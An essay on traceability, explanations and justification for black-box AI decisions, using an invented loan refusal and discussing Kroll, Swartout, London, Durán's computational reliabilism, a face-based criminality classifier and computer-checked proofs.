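# Traceability, explainability and the case for relying on black-box AI decisions

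## Records, traces, explanations and justifications

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Many machine-learning systems are black boxes. Banks use them to score loan applications, hospitals to read scans, and employers to sort job candidates. Some of them predict very well, but the people who must act on a prediction, or live with its consequences, often still want to know where it came from. Philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about how much that wish should count, when it is reasonable to believe an output if nobody can follow how it was produced, and what a bank or a hospital owes the person affected.

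Much of the disagreement arises because people use "transparency" to mean different things. A regulator who asks for it may want a file of documents, while an engineer may want a printout of the calculation. A customer may want a reason she can understand, or an argument that the decision was right. An organisation can supply any one of these without the others.

In an invented case, Marta asks a bank for a loan of 12,000 euros over four years. The bank's model estimates a 23 percent chance that she will fail to repay (default). The bank lends only to applicants below 20 percent, so it turns her down.

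### Programmed rules and trained models

A lender that uses a programmed rule might refuse Marta a loan because her repayments would exceed 40 percent of her income. Someone chose that limit, presumably for a reason, and a colleague can ask what it was.

For a trained model, programmers instead write a training procedure and supply it with, say, 200,000 old loans and a note of which borrowers defaulted. The procedure searches for settings that make the model's predictions fit those outcomes. Suppose the result at Marta's bank is 800 small decision trees. Each tree applies six yes-or-no tests to an applicant (such as whether they have been at their current address for under seven months, or whether their card balance is above 3,100 euros) and ends in a small positive or negative number. The computer adds the 800 numbers to get a total s and converts it into a probability with the formula p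 = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For Marta, s is −1.21, so p is about 0.23.

Nobody at the bank chose seven months or 3,100 euros. The engineers can explain every line of the training procedure, but the only reason they can give for a cut-off at seven months rather than nine is that seven fitted the old loans better. Some lenders instead use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow, such as a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. Data can also set the points on a scorecard, but a clerk can still add up the score.

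### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state deliberately hides how its system works. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning, which prevent even a skilled reader with full access from understanding the system. A court order can end the bank's secrecy, and Marta can hire an expert to read the code, but neither makes 800 interacting trees easier to understand.

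The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that Burrell did not define "opacity", and it classes her point about complexity as a variant of what philosophers of science call epistemic opacity. The usual definition of that term comes from Humphreys's paper on scientific simulations, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of them.

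A process is epistemically opaque in the plain sense to anyone who lacks knowledge of just one relevant element. A car engine is therefore opaque to most drivers, though it may stop being opaque to those who take a class. Essential opacity is the more philosophically important kind, and Humphreys supports it by observing that most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

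Whether the loan model is essentially opaque depends on which elements of the process count as relevant, and Humphreys allows that to vary with the kind of process. Marta's score took 4,800 tests and 799 additions. A patient clerk could redo them in a few days, so if the relevant elements are the steps, the model is not essentially opaque. If they include the reasons why those steps should track her likelihood of repaying, the clerk would not learn them by redoing the steps. Redoing a large language model's steps by hand is impractical, because such a model can perform billions of multiplications for each word it produces, and a single billion would take about thirty-two years at one per second.

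Humphreys attributes opacity to the nature of the observer, and Burrell attributes part of it to the observer's skills. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations. The dispute matters less to Marta than to philosophers, because on either account, training the bank's engineers further would leave the model about as opaque as before.

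### Two meanings of traceability

Record traceability means having documents and logs that show how and for what purpose people built a system, and what it did in a given case. A reasoning trace is an account of the steps by which the system reached a particular output. People use the word "traceability" for both. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, covers both under a single heading. It requires developers to log the application's inputs and outputs. Where the results involve chance and someone needs to reproduce them, developers must also store the network's intermediate computations or justify not doing so.

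The computer scientist Joshua Kroll set out the record sense of traceability in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). He argues that records must show how a system worked and also how its makers created it and for what purpose, so that a reader can see why it behaves as it does. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability similarly, as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. In Marta's case, the log would hold the date, the model's version number, the input data, the score of 0.23, the limit of 0.20 and the refusal. A folder behind the log should show where the 200,000 old loans came from, who tested the model, and who chose the 20 percent limit and why.

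*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) proposes extending the record beyond one organisation. Decision provenance is information about the chain of inputs that led to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its flow-on effects. Data usually passes through several firms, and people lose sight of it at each technical or organisational boundary. The paper gives the example of a faulty sensor whose reading causes problems in distant systems. In Marta's case, the error might be an unpaid phone bill that belongs to a different Marta. The phone company reports it to a credit bureau, the bureau sells the file to the bank, and the bank refuses the loan. The bank's own log would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone find the mistake. The paper is a proposal, though, and according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines the social network's recommender, the literature describes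 what should be traceable but doesn't map where provenance breaks down in a large working system.

Even inside one organisation, what an auditor can learn from a record depends on how detailed it is. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) grades the records of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. The lowest grade consists of technical documents plus logs in whatever detail the provider chooses, which is roughly what European law now requires. The next grade lets an auditor recover the steps behind a decision and put them in order, which most monitoring tools already allow. The grade above that lets the auditor rerun a step with one thing changed and everything else, including chance, held constant. The auditor needs this ability to determine which component caused the outcome. For example, the log can't show whether the bank would have lent to Marta if she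 had lived at her address for four years instead of four months. The bank can find out in a fraction of a second by rerunning the model with that change, provided it still has the exact model that scored her.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) reviews the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release and run software and AI systems. By default, none of them records a fingerprint computed from the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools and settings that ran. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents do assign version numbers, but the same number can later refer to something different. In the case that prompted the survey, the identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records for a release, so the records could not show which system had passed the tests.

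Azarang's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it covers what manuals describe, which may differ from what the platforms do in use. Azarang also acknowledges that ordinary software fingerprints are enough where the parts cannot vary separately. This applies to a bank that keeps its 800 trees and all their settings in one fixed file.

### Explanations, and what would justify the refusal

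Suppose the bank has kept everything and sends Marta the full computation. She can do nothing with the results of 4,800 tests. She wants an explanation, an account that a person can understand, and the bank is likely to send her a letter saying it declined because of her short time at her present address and her card balance.

If a separate method worked out those reasons afterwards, without reading the model, the letter contains a post hoc explanation. One common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input, such as the address or the card balance, a share of the credit for the output. A counterfactual explanation states a small change that would have changed the result, for example that Marta would have got her loan if her balance had been under 2,000 euros. If the bank had used a language model, there might also be a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that such a model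 writes before its answer. A chain of thought reads like a trace but may not be one.

Any of these can be unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. A clear, courteous letter is not evidence of faithfulness, because the bank may have picked two phrases from a stock list.

A faithful letter would still not show that the bank was right. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to show that the data were correct and were Marta's. It would have to show that of past applicants with scores near 23 percent, about 23 in 100 did default, and that 20 percent is a sensible place to stop lending. Someone would also have to defend counting a recent move against a borrower at all. (Philosophers draw a related line between motivating reasons, which in fact moved the decider, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the decision whether or not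 they moved anyone.)

It is easy to imagine banks that have some of these things and lack others:

- One bank has complete logs but has overwritten the old model, so nobody can recover the steps behind Marta's score.
- Another has lost its logs and kept the model. If Marta applies again with the same details, an engineer can print every step.
- A small lender has no model and no files. The manager tells Marta, truthfully, that he never lends to people who have just moved. She has a faithful explanation of what may be a bad decision.
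- With the other Marta's phone bill in the data, the log can be accurate, the trace complete and the letter faithful ("because of a missed payment"), and the refusal still has no justification.

The reverse of that last case is more contentious. Nobody kept a log or wrote a letter, and nobody can follow the computation, but the model has an excellent record on applicants like Marta. Computational reliabilism, a position in philosophy, holds that reliability by itself justifies belief in the score.

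Records of AI agents also show what happened without necessarily showing what made it acceptable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows that an agent sent a message, but may not show which user request authorised the recipient or which organisational policy permitted the action. Storing more is a poor remedy, since detailed logs expose private data to developers and auditors who don't need it. Marta's log similarly contains the figure 0.20 but doesn't show who approved it.

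### Kroll's case for governing through records

Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that records can support reliance on a computer system even when nobody can understand its steps, and that calling a computer system wholly inscrutable is a category error. People build a system for a purpose and, before using it, decide on some grounds, good or bad, that it is fit for that purpose. An outsider can demand those grounds and test them without understanding the mechanism. If the builders simply ran a learning procedure over some data and never asked what the results should capture, Kroll calls this malpractice and blames them rather than the technology.

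He describes two ways to understand a system without looking at its steps. The "intensional" way is to study its design, including the requirements, the alternatives the designers rejected and the tests. The "extensional" way is to measure its inputs, its outputs and what happens afterwards. At Marta's bank, the first would mean reading the validation report, and the second could mean comparing predicted defaults with real ones each year, group by group.

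In Kroll's own credit example, a model has picked up a correlation between good clothes and creditworthiness. The correlation may be strong, but nice clothes do not make someone creditworthy, and a borrower who hears about the pattern can exploit it by borrowing a suit. Kroll expects a competent review to reject the model, which reviewers can do without an explanation of any single refusal. He is wary of such explanations anyway. Wrong outputs come with explanations too, and people tend to believe machines, so a plausible explanation of a mistake can do harm.

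Much of this is hard to dispute. The bank did choose to use the model, and it can show its grounds or admit that it has none. The argument is weakest on complexity. Kroll responds in a footnote that aviation systems are also complex but have robust guarantees. But aviation engineers start from properties that must always hold (when the pilot moves a control, the control surface responds) and test against them. Nobody can specify in advance which applicants will repay, which is why the bank trained a model. The bank can test how the model performs across many applicants, but Marta's complaint is about her own case. Kroll also concedes that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand, that audits cannot guarantee to uncover them, and that design records generally do not reach the people who need them.

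Kroll and Humphreys differ more in tone than in substance. Humphreys is concerned with what a person can know about a process, and Kroll with what evidence an institution can give for its choice. The bank's engineers may be unable to survey the model but still able to hand over the validation report.

### Swartout and the demand for justification

People wanted programs to justify their advice long before today's machine learning. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) begins its introduction with the sentence "Computers can be inscrutable." William Swartout worked on expert systems, programs that give advice by applying a specialist's rules of thumb. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that helped doctors set the dose of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one.

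In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud while Swartout answered and a tape recorder ran. He did not formally analyze the transcripts, so they offer only tentative evidence of what doctors want. Users asked how the program calculated a figure and what its own questions meant. They also asked for justifications. One wanted to know why the dose should be reduced for a while, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

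The program could already print a trace of its steps in English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reproduces one for a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disorder. The program had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The trace was accurate, but several lines were bookkeeping that Swartout thought more likely to confuse a physician than enlighten one, and it only hinted that the dose was about to fall. For a patient with high blood calcium, the program could likewise report a factor of 0.75, but it could not give the medical reason for the reduction. Calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, which can cause a dangerous rhythm.

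Swartout therefore wanted programs to justify their actions as well as describe them. He defined a justification as an account of why a system's actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain", in this case medicine. Expert systems lacked those principles because they ran correctly without them, just as a cook can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers had used the medical knowledge to write the code but had not included it in the program.

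His remedy was a second program, XPLAIN, that wrote the advisor. It worked from a store of medical facts and a store of general principles, such as that a patient should get less of a drug if something in their condition makes its harmful effects worse. As XPLAIN broke the goal of administering digitalis into smaller and smaller steps, it recorded how each step followed from the facts and principles. When a doctor asked why, it built the answer from that record. Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major portions of the old advisor.

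The remedy worked because somebody knew the principles and could write them down. But the 800 trees in Marta's case were learned from data on old loans, and no lending officer ever reasoned that seven months at an address separates good risks from bad ones. However carefully the bank keeps its files, they contain no such reasoning. A justification for refusing her would have to rest on something else, most obviously how often the model has been right.

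## Philosophical arguments for trusting predictions that nobody can trace

Doctors have prescribed many drugs without knowing how they worked, because patients who took them got better. Some philosophers argue that, similarly, a person can reasonably believe a black-box model's prediction if the model has been right often enough on similar cases, even though nobody can trace how it reached that prediction. Most of the debate concerns medicine, where a wrong prediction can kill someone, but doctors often find out eventually whether a prediction was wrong.

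### London's argument from medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a much-discussed argument for trusting predictions that nobody can trace. He challenged the expectation, which Swartout shared, that an adviser should justify advice from the principles of the field. London thinks this expectation suits structural engineers, who know how materials behave under load. They can explain why a bridge needs a particular design, and the explanation is good evidence that the bridge will stand. He argues that doctors know their subject far less well.

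He starts from the premise that medical theories are often less secure than trial results. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large late-stage trials, fail there. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The investigators stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

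London next argues that doctors already accept treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. He also borrows an example from Aristotle, in which a healer who has learned from experience that chicken is good for patients may do better than a theorist who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean.

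He adds that a plausible theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. By then many women had undergone a more damaging operation than they needed.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing should count for more than explanation. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should try the system on several sets of data and look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. They should then compare it with ordinary care in a trial measuring outcomes that matter to patients, and keep checking it once it is in use. He calls a blanket preference for simpler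 models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance that it brings some compensating benefit.

London also warns that a model people can read may mislead them. Suppose a hospital's model links a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of readmission. A doctor who sees this link still does not know what the negative test indicates, and trying to prevent readmissions by ordering fewer tests would be a mistake.

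I think the historical cases support a narrower conclusion than London's, given what went wrong in them.

The surgeons had relied on a theory without testing it, which is a reason to test theories but not to do without an explanation after the test. Theory can also help with patients whom trials barely cover. For example, Swartout's digitalis program reduced the dose for people with high blood calcium, and doctors had a physiological reason to expect them to need less. London accepts that patients in the clinic often differ from those in trials, but he replies that doctors then fall back on personal judgement, which is also hard to inspect.

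### The clinical value of interpretability

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that London too quickly assumes accurate outputs will make patients healthier. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor interprets it correctly and acts on it. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even a small mistake, and they are more likely to reject one that seems opaque.

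Some invented numbers show how a less accurate model could do more good. Suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose 150 of 1,000 patients. A black box would correct 120 of those errors and an interpretable model only 100. If the doctors accept half of the black box's corrections and four-fifths of the interpretable model's, the black box helps 60 patients and the interpretable model helps 80. (This ignores the cases in which either model talks a doctor out of a correct diagnosis.)

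Accuracy also matters more for some jobs than for others. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some medical practitioners wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to flag suspicious areas of an image for them to examine themselves. A doctor with the second aim may care more about why the system flagged an area than about how often it is right. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that designers have reason to respect a widespread preference for interpretable systems, even if it is a prejudice, because a system that doctors refuse to use benefits nobody. They add that some researchers doubt that simpler models have to be less accurate.

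This is a good reply to anyone who would choose a system on its laboratory accuracy alone. It is less damaging to London, who had asked for trials against ordinary care, because such a trial would show whether doctors ignored the black box. Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban black boxes. They reject a blanket preference for accuracy, as London rejected a blanket preference for simplicity, and both positions are compatible with testing the two kinds of model on real patients with real doctors. They still disagree about what a hospital should do before anyone has run that trial. London's argument presumes in favour of the more accurate model, and that presumption is not obviously justified.

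### Computational reliabilism

While London proposes a policy for medicine, Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, offers a general theory of when a person may believe an algorithm's output. His theory builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even without knowing how the retina works.

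Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets out two definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. Under the first, which he attributes to supporters of transparency, a person is justified if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached the output, and the person has reasons to believe that it did reach it that way. Under his own definition, computational reliabilism, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of what Durán calls reliability indicators.

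Marta's bank could satisfy the transparency definition by printing the results of all 800 trees, along with evidence that the printout was genuine. Durán's definition would instead require evidence that the model's predictions are usually correct for applicants like her.

By reliability Durán means more than a good record so far. A reliable algorithm has a propensity to give true outputs, so it would usually be right across a suitable range of cases, including ones it has not met. This excludes a model that has merely been lucky. But nobody can observe a propensity directly, and people have to infer it from the indicators, which come in three types:

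- Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, and also how the developers collected the data, chose the design and checked the results.
- Computer-based scientific practice covers how well the algorithm draws on expert knowledge and on accepted theories, concepts and causal models.
- The social construction of reliability covers what happens when other people debate the outputs, try to replicate them, and accept or reject them.

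His main positive example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data in 2020 and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. It used a search method with a good record on similar problems and contained knowledge about how drugs act on the proteins that help the virus enter cells. Other researchers objected that baricitinib could weaken the body's antiviral defences and leave some patients open to infections such as herpes. The team largely accepted the concern, and the debate helped settle which patients the suggestion was sound for.

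Durán admits that he has no ranking of the indicators and no rule for resolving conflicts between them. This matters in cases like radical mastectomy, which London discusses in his history of breast surgery. The operation had a theory behind it, experts who believed in it and a profession that accepted it, so for decades it would have done well on the second and third types of indicator despite lacking a proper test. Durán can answer that he treats technical performance as necessary, so an untested treatment fails. But then the verdict depends mostly on testing, and agreement among experts should count for much less when nobody has tested what they agree on.

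Durán and London also differ over theory. Durán dismisses algorithms that find patterns without drawing on established knowledge as "just a bunch of data analysis", and he thinks they are unlikely to deserve scientific credit however well they predict. He allows an exception where the relevant experts later assess the output, for instance in clinical trials. Lithium qualifies for that exception, and a black box that had passed the trials London wants presumably would too.

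### The regress argument

Reliabilists also argue against the alternative. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what a doctor learns when a second algorithm explains the first. Suppose algorithm A classifies moles, and algorithm P reports, perhaps with an appealing heatmap, that A relied on a mole's size, shape and colour. The doctor needs a reason to believe P before she can accept this as an account of A. If P must be transparent before she may believe it, she needs a third algorithm to explain P, and then a fourth to explain the third. In a later reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they call this the algorithm regress.

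The argument shows that a post hoc explanation is not enough, because somebody must also establish that it is faithful to the model. The argument does not apply to models that people can read directly. For example, a clerk who adds up the points on a credit scorecard can see how the score was calculated without using a second algorithm.

Reliabilists in particular should accept another answer to the regress. If a reliable algorithm can justify belief in its outputs without being transparent, then so can P, whose outputs are explanations, if it is reliable. Researchers could test this by building models whose workings they already know, running P on them, and counting how often it explains them correctly. If P does well, the regress stops there. It is an empirical question whether any existing explanation method would pass such a test.

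At one point, Durán and Jongsma propose adding transparency to the list of reliability indicators and describe it as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, noticed that this is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's main claim that reliabilism does not require transparency. The reply to critics restates the main claim without explaining why transparency was described as necessary. The most charitable reading is that transparency is one useful indicator among several.

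### A face classifier for criminality

Durán's main negative example is a program that sorted men into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. For their 2016 paper *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom were convicted or wanted criminals. The best classifier, a neural network, correctly classified 89.51 percent of the photographs held back from its training. A program that always answered "non-criminal" would have been right about 61 percent of the time.

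Durán gives a higher figure, and it is a mistake. He takes the number 0.9540 from the same paper and says that the network classified about 95 percent of faces correctly. That number is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. If someone picks one criminal and one non-criminal at random, an AUC of 0.954 means that the network gives the criminal the higher score about 95 times in 100. It does not say how many faces end up on the right side of the cut-off. (The original has a slip of its own. It lists 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, which makes 771 rather than 730.)

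The correction makes little difference to Durán's point, because a score of 89.51 percent, though impressive, is still no reason to believe that a man is a criminal. Durán argues that this is because the network has no connection with what anyone knows about crime. Criminality depends on laws, courts and social circumstances, but the network used only the pixels of a face. In his terms, it did well on technical performance but badly on scientific practice.

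A simpler diagnosis is that the technical evidence was bad too. The criminals' photographs came from police forces and wanted notices. The other men's came from the internet, many of them official portraits for the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents. A network could have learned to tell the two sources apart. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) similarly attributes the high accuracies in several such papers to differences other than criminality between the two sets of images.

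Wu and Zhang tried to rule out such errors. They randomly labelled the faces "criminal" or "non-criminal", retrained the classifiers, and saw accuracy fall to 48 percent. This is good evidence that the classifiers had not simply memorised faces, but it is no evidence against a difference between the sources, because random labels break the link between label and source as thoroughly as the link between label and crime. They also added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, which lowered the network's accuracy to about 77 percent. But this noise would not hide a more relaxed expression or signs of a comfortable life.

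*Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) concedes that the original study did not control for faint differences in facial expression. The study also could not control for social and economic status, and the response says the classifier would probably do worse with that control. It calls treating a conviction as the plain truth about a person a serious oversight.

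In the same reply, Wu and Zhang make a calculation that matters for any classifier of rare things. They take 0.36 percent as the share of criminals in the population, and assume that the network flags 89 percent of criminals and 7 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 men, it would then flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the 99,640 others, so 4.39 percent of the flagged men would be criminals. Wu and Zhang offered this to calm their critics and said they strongly opposed any practical use of the method.

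On these assumptions, the network gives true outputs about 93 percent of the time, so it passes reliabilism's "most of the time" test. Yet when it calls a man a criminal, it is wrong more than 95 percent of the time. A reliabilist therefore has to ask how reliable an algorithm is when it gives this particular answer, as well as how reliable it is overall. A reliabilist who does this, and who also requires the test data to resemble the cases in which people will use the system, can reject the classifier without any theory of crime.

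### Which group counts

The same problem arises when an algorithm works better for some people than for others. If a diagnostic system is right about 890 of 900 patients in one group and 60 of 100 in another, it is 95 percent accurate overall but 60 percent accurate for patients in the smaller group.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) raises a difficulty for computational reliabilism. People can measure an AI system's reliability for the whole population, a local community, a protected group or patients with a particular disease. The results may differ, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one level to the others. Epistemologists have long known a version of this difficulty as the generality problem. The process that produces a belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and its reliability changes with the description.

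The narrowest group for which the figures differ is not always the best one to use, because it may contain too few earlier patients. In the example, the smaller group is clearly the right one, and a doctor who told a patient in it that the system was 95 percent reliable would be misleading her. But she also belongs to an age group, has other illnesses and takes certain drugs, and each further detail leaves fewer earlier patients to compare her with. If the system was right for 60 of 100 patients, the usual margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. If it was right for 6 of 10, the margin is about 30 points, and the figure is nearly useless. Once every detail is included, the group contains only her, so there are no earlier results to use.

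Marta could make the same complaint about her loan. The bank may have good reliability figures for all its applicants and fair ones for people who have just moved, but very few for recent movers who also carry a card balance like hers and have never missed a payment. Somebody has to decide which of these groups is relevant, because the figures don't show which. To decide, they need some idea of what causes people to default, and this is a modest point in favour of theory.

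### Disagreement and updates

A doctor often has her own opinion about which treatment is best, and the system may recommend a different one. If a colleague disagreed with her, she could ask for reasons and look for the flaw, but she can't do that with a black box. Hatherley describes the result as a stalemate between two advisers with the same evidence. Computational reliabilism suggests resolving it by deferring to whichever is more reliable, the doctor or the system.

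The diagnostic system above shows how much this depends on the choice of group. Suppose the doctor is right about 85 percent of patients in both groups, there are only two possible diagnoses, and her errors are independent of the system's. Over all 1,000 patients, she and the system will disagree about 185 times, and the system will be right in 77 percent of those disagreements. In the smaller group, they will disagree about 43 times, and the system will be right in only 21 percent of those cases. If she always defers to the system because of the overall figure, she will usually be wrong to do so when they disagree about a patient in the smaller group.

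In practice the doctor may not have these numbers. Hatherley notes that it is often unclear whether the system or the doctor is more reliable, and that claims of superhuman accuracy have tended to shrink under scrutiny. Durán and Jongsma say that doctors should not follow even a reliable system blindly, but knowing that a system is reliable is not enough to know when to depart from its output. In their reply to critics, they say that a doctor should understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure. If she knows that a scan was blurred, she has a reason to distrust that output even if the system is reliable overall, and she can know this without seeing inside the model.

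A pattern that a system has learned correctly can also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that has learned, correctly, that patients from one postal district tend to have more serious cancers because of a toxic factory there. Five years later the factory has closed, but the system still treats doubtful scans from that district as serious, and some patients have operations they do not need. The error is hard to spot because removing a harmless tumour looks like a successful treatment. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it.

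The obvious remedy is to retrain the system on newer data, but this creates a problem Hatherley calls update opacity, in which users cannot understand how or why an update has changed the system's behaviour. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters one patient's details and gets diagnosis x. After an update, she enters identical details for another patient and gets diagnosis y. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, because adding training data sometimes lowers a model's accuracy, either overall or for the group it serves worst. Two hospitals that update their own copies of the same system can also get different diagnoses for identical patients.

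Users learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which people working with an updated model did markedly worse until they had learned how it now behaved. He considers remedies such as keeping updates compatible with what users already expect, and finds risks or serious limitations in each.

This weakens the comparison with aspirin. As Véliz and colleagues point out, aspirin works in the same way from one decade to the next, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Unlike a century of experience with aspirin, ten years of experience with a system updated every month may cover 120 different systems, the last of which has been in use for only a few weeks. London's proposal includes continued testing after release, so it can cope with this in principle, but someone must repeat the tests after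 each update that could matter and know which version produced which output. Azarang's survey of software platforms suggests that many organisations could not be sure of knowing the version.

### From belief to action

A doctor who is justified in believing a prediction still has to decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for justified action. Their example is an algorithm that predicts an increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. For the baby's safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

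Two doctors who believe the same prediction can reasonably act on it differently. Suppose one thinks that failing to treat an infected baby is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy one. She should treat whenever the risk of infection, p, satisfies 19p > 1 − p, which means a risk above 5 percent. A colleague who thinks it is only 4 times as bad should treat when the risk is above 20 percent. If the algorithm puts the risk at 10 percent, she will treat the baby and he will wait. They disagree about how bad the two mistakes are, so more accurate predictions would not settle their disagreement.

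Véliz and colleagues accept Durán and Jongsma's distinction between belief and action, but object that the two are hard to separate in medicine. An algorithm that seems only to report facts may include somebody's view of what counts as a healthy or normal body. One that recommends chemotherapy may include a judgement about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. If the algorithm is a black box, neither doctor nor patient can easily find out what that judgement is, and the patient may consent to a treatment that reflects values she doesn't share.

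Durán and Jongsma partly grant this. They suggest that a system should offer a ranked list of suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, instead of a single recommendation, and that doctor and patient should then discuss what the patient wants. They agree with their critics that how much weight black boxes should have in treatment decisions is still an open question. A list helps, but somebody still has to decide what to rank the treatments by. If the order reflects expected years of life, the patient needs to know that. The designers can tell her in one sentence, without explaining the model's computations, provided they chose the goal themselves and wrote it down.

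At Marta's bank, too, the model supplies the 23 percent prediction and people set the 20 percent limit. Reliabilism, if it works, supports believing the prediction, but the bank has to defend the limit on other grounds.

### Knowledge and understanding

So far the question has been whether a person may believe an output, but scientists usually also want to understand why something is so. A reliable instrument can give them knowledge without that understanding. Many people assume that a black box can provide at most knowledge, because understanding would require seeing inside it.

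The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a machine-learning model is a lack of evidence linking the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty. She thinks the model's opacity matters much less. For example, when a model classifies skin lesions from photographs, doctors already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is connected with the disease. This evidence lets them learn something about the disease from the model's success, even if they cannot follow its computations.

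The criminality classifier illustrates her point with the opposite case, because Wu and Zhang did look for the facial features that mattered. They used a separate method to find the parts of the face that best distinguished the two groups, and then measured them. On average, the criminals' upper lips were 19.6 percent more curved, the inner corners of their eyes were 5.6 percent closer together, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 23.4 percent smaller. (These figures are calculated from the averages in the paper's table. The paper's text swaps the first and the last.) These findings are clear, but they explain nothing about crime, since nobody has evidence connecting lips with crime, and a slight difference in expression between the two sets of photographs could account for them.

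Scientists can sometimes gather evidence that a method's results match reality even when they can't check those results directly. Nobody could compare the first image of a black hole, which the Event Horizon Telescope team published in 2019, with the black hole itself, and many different images would have fitted the sparse data. The team had four groups make images separately, and all four found a ring. It also tested its methods on artificial data from known shapes, including a disc with no hole, to see whether they would produce a ring where there was none. Such tests give people grounds to believe the ring is real, but to understand why it is there, they need a theory of how light and hot gas behave near a black hole.

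Sullivan's argument about understanding the phenomenon is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that people understand the model or why it gave a particular output. A dermatologist may learn from a classifier that lesions carry more information than she had thought, and still not know why it called a particular patient's mole malignant. Anyone who wants to contest a single decision needs to know why the model gave that output.

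### Proofs that a computer has checked

A person can check every step of a mathematical proof and still not fully understand it. The four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that if any map needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest such map, so no map needs a fifth colour.

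Some mathematicians were uneasy, partly because no person could check all the cases by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of that worry by completing a version of the proof written entirely in the language of Coq, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and the part that does the checking is small enough for experts to examine closely. Another complaint remained, that working through hundreds of cases gives little idea of why the number is four.

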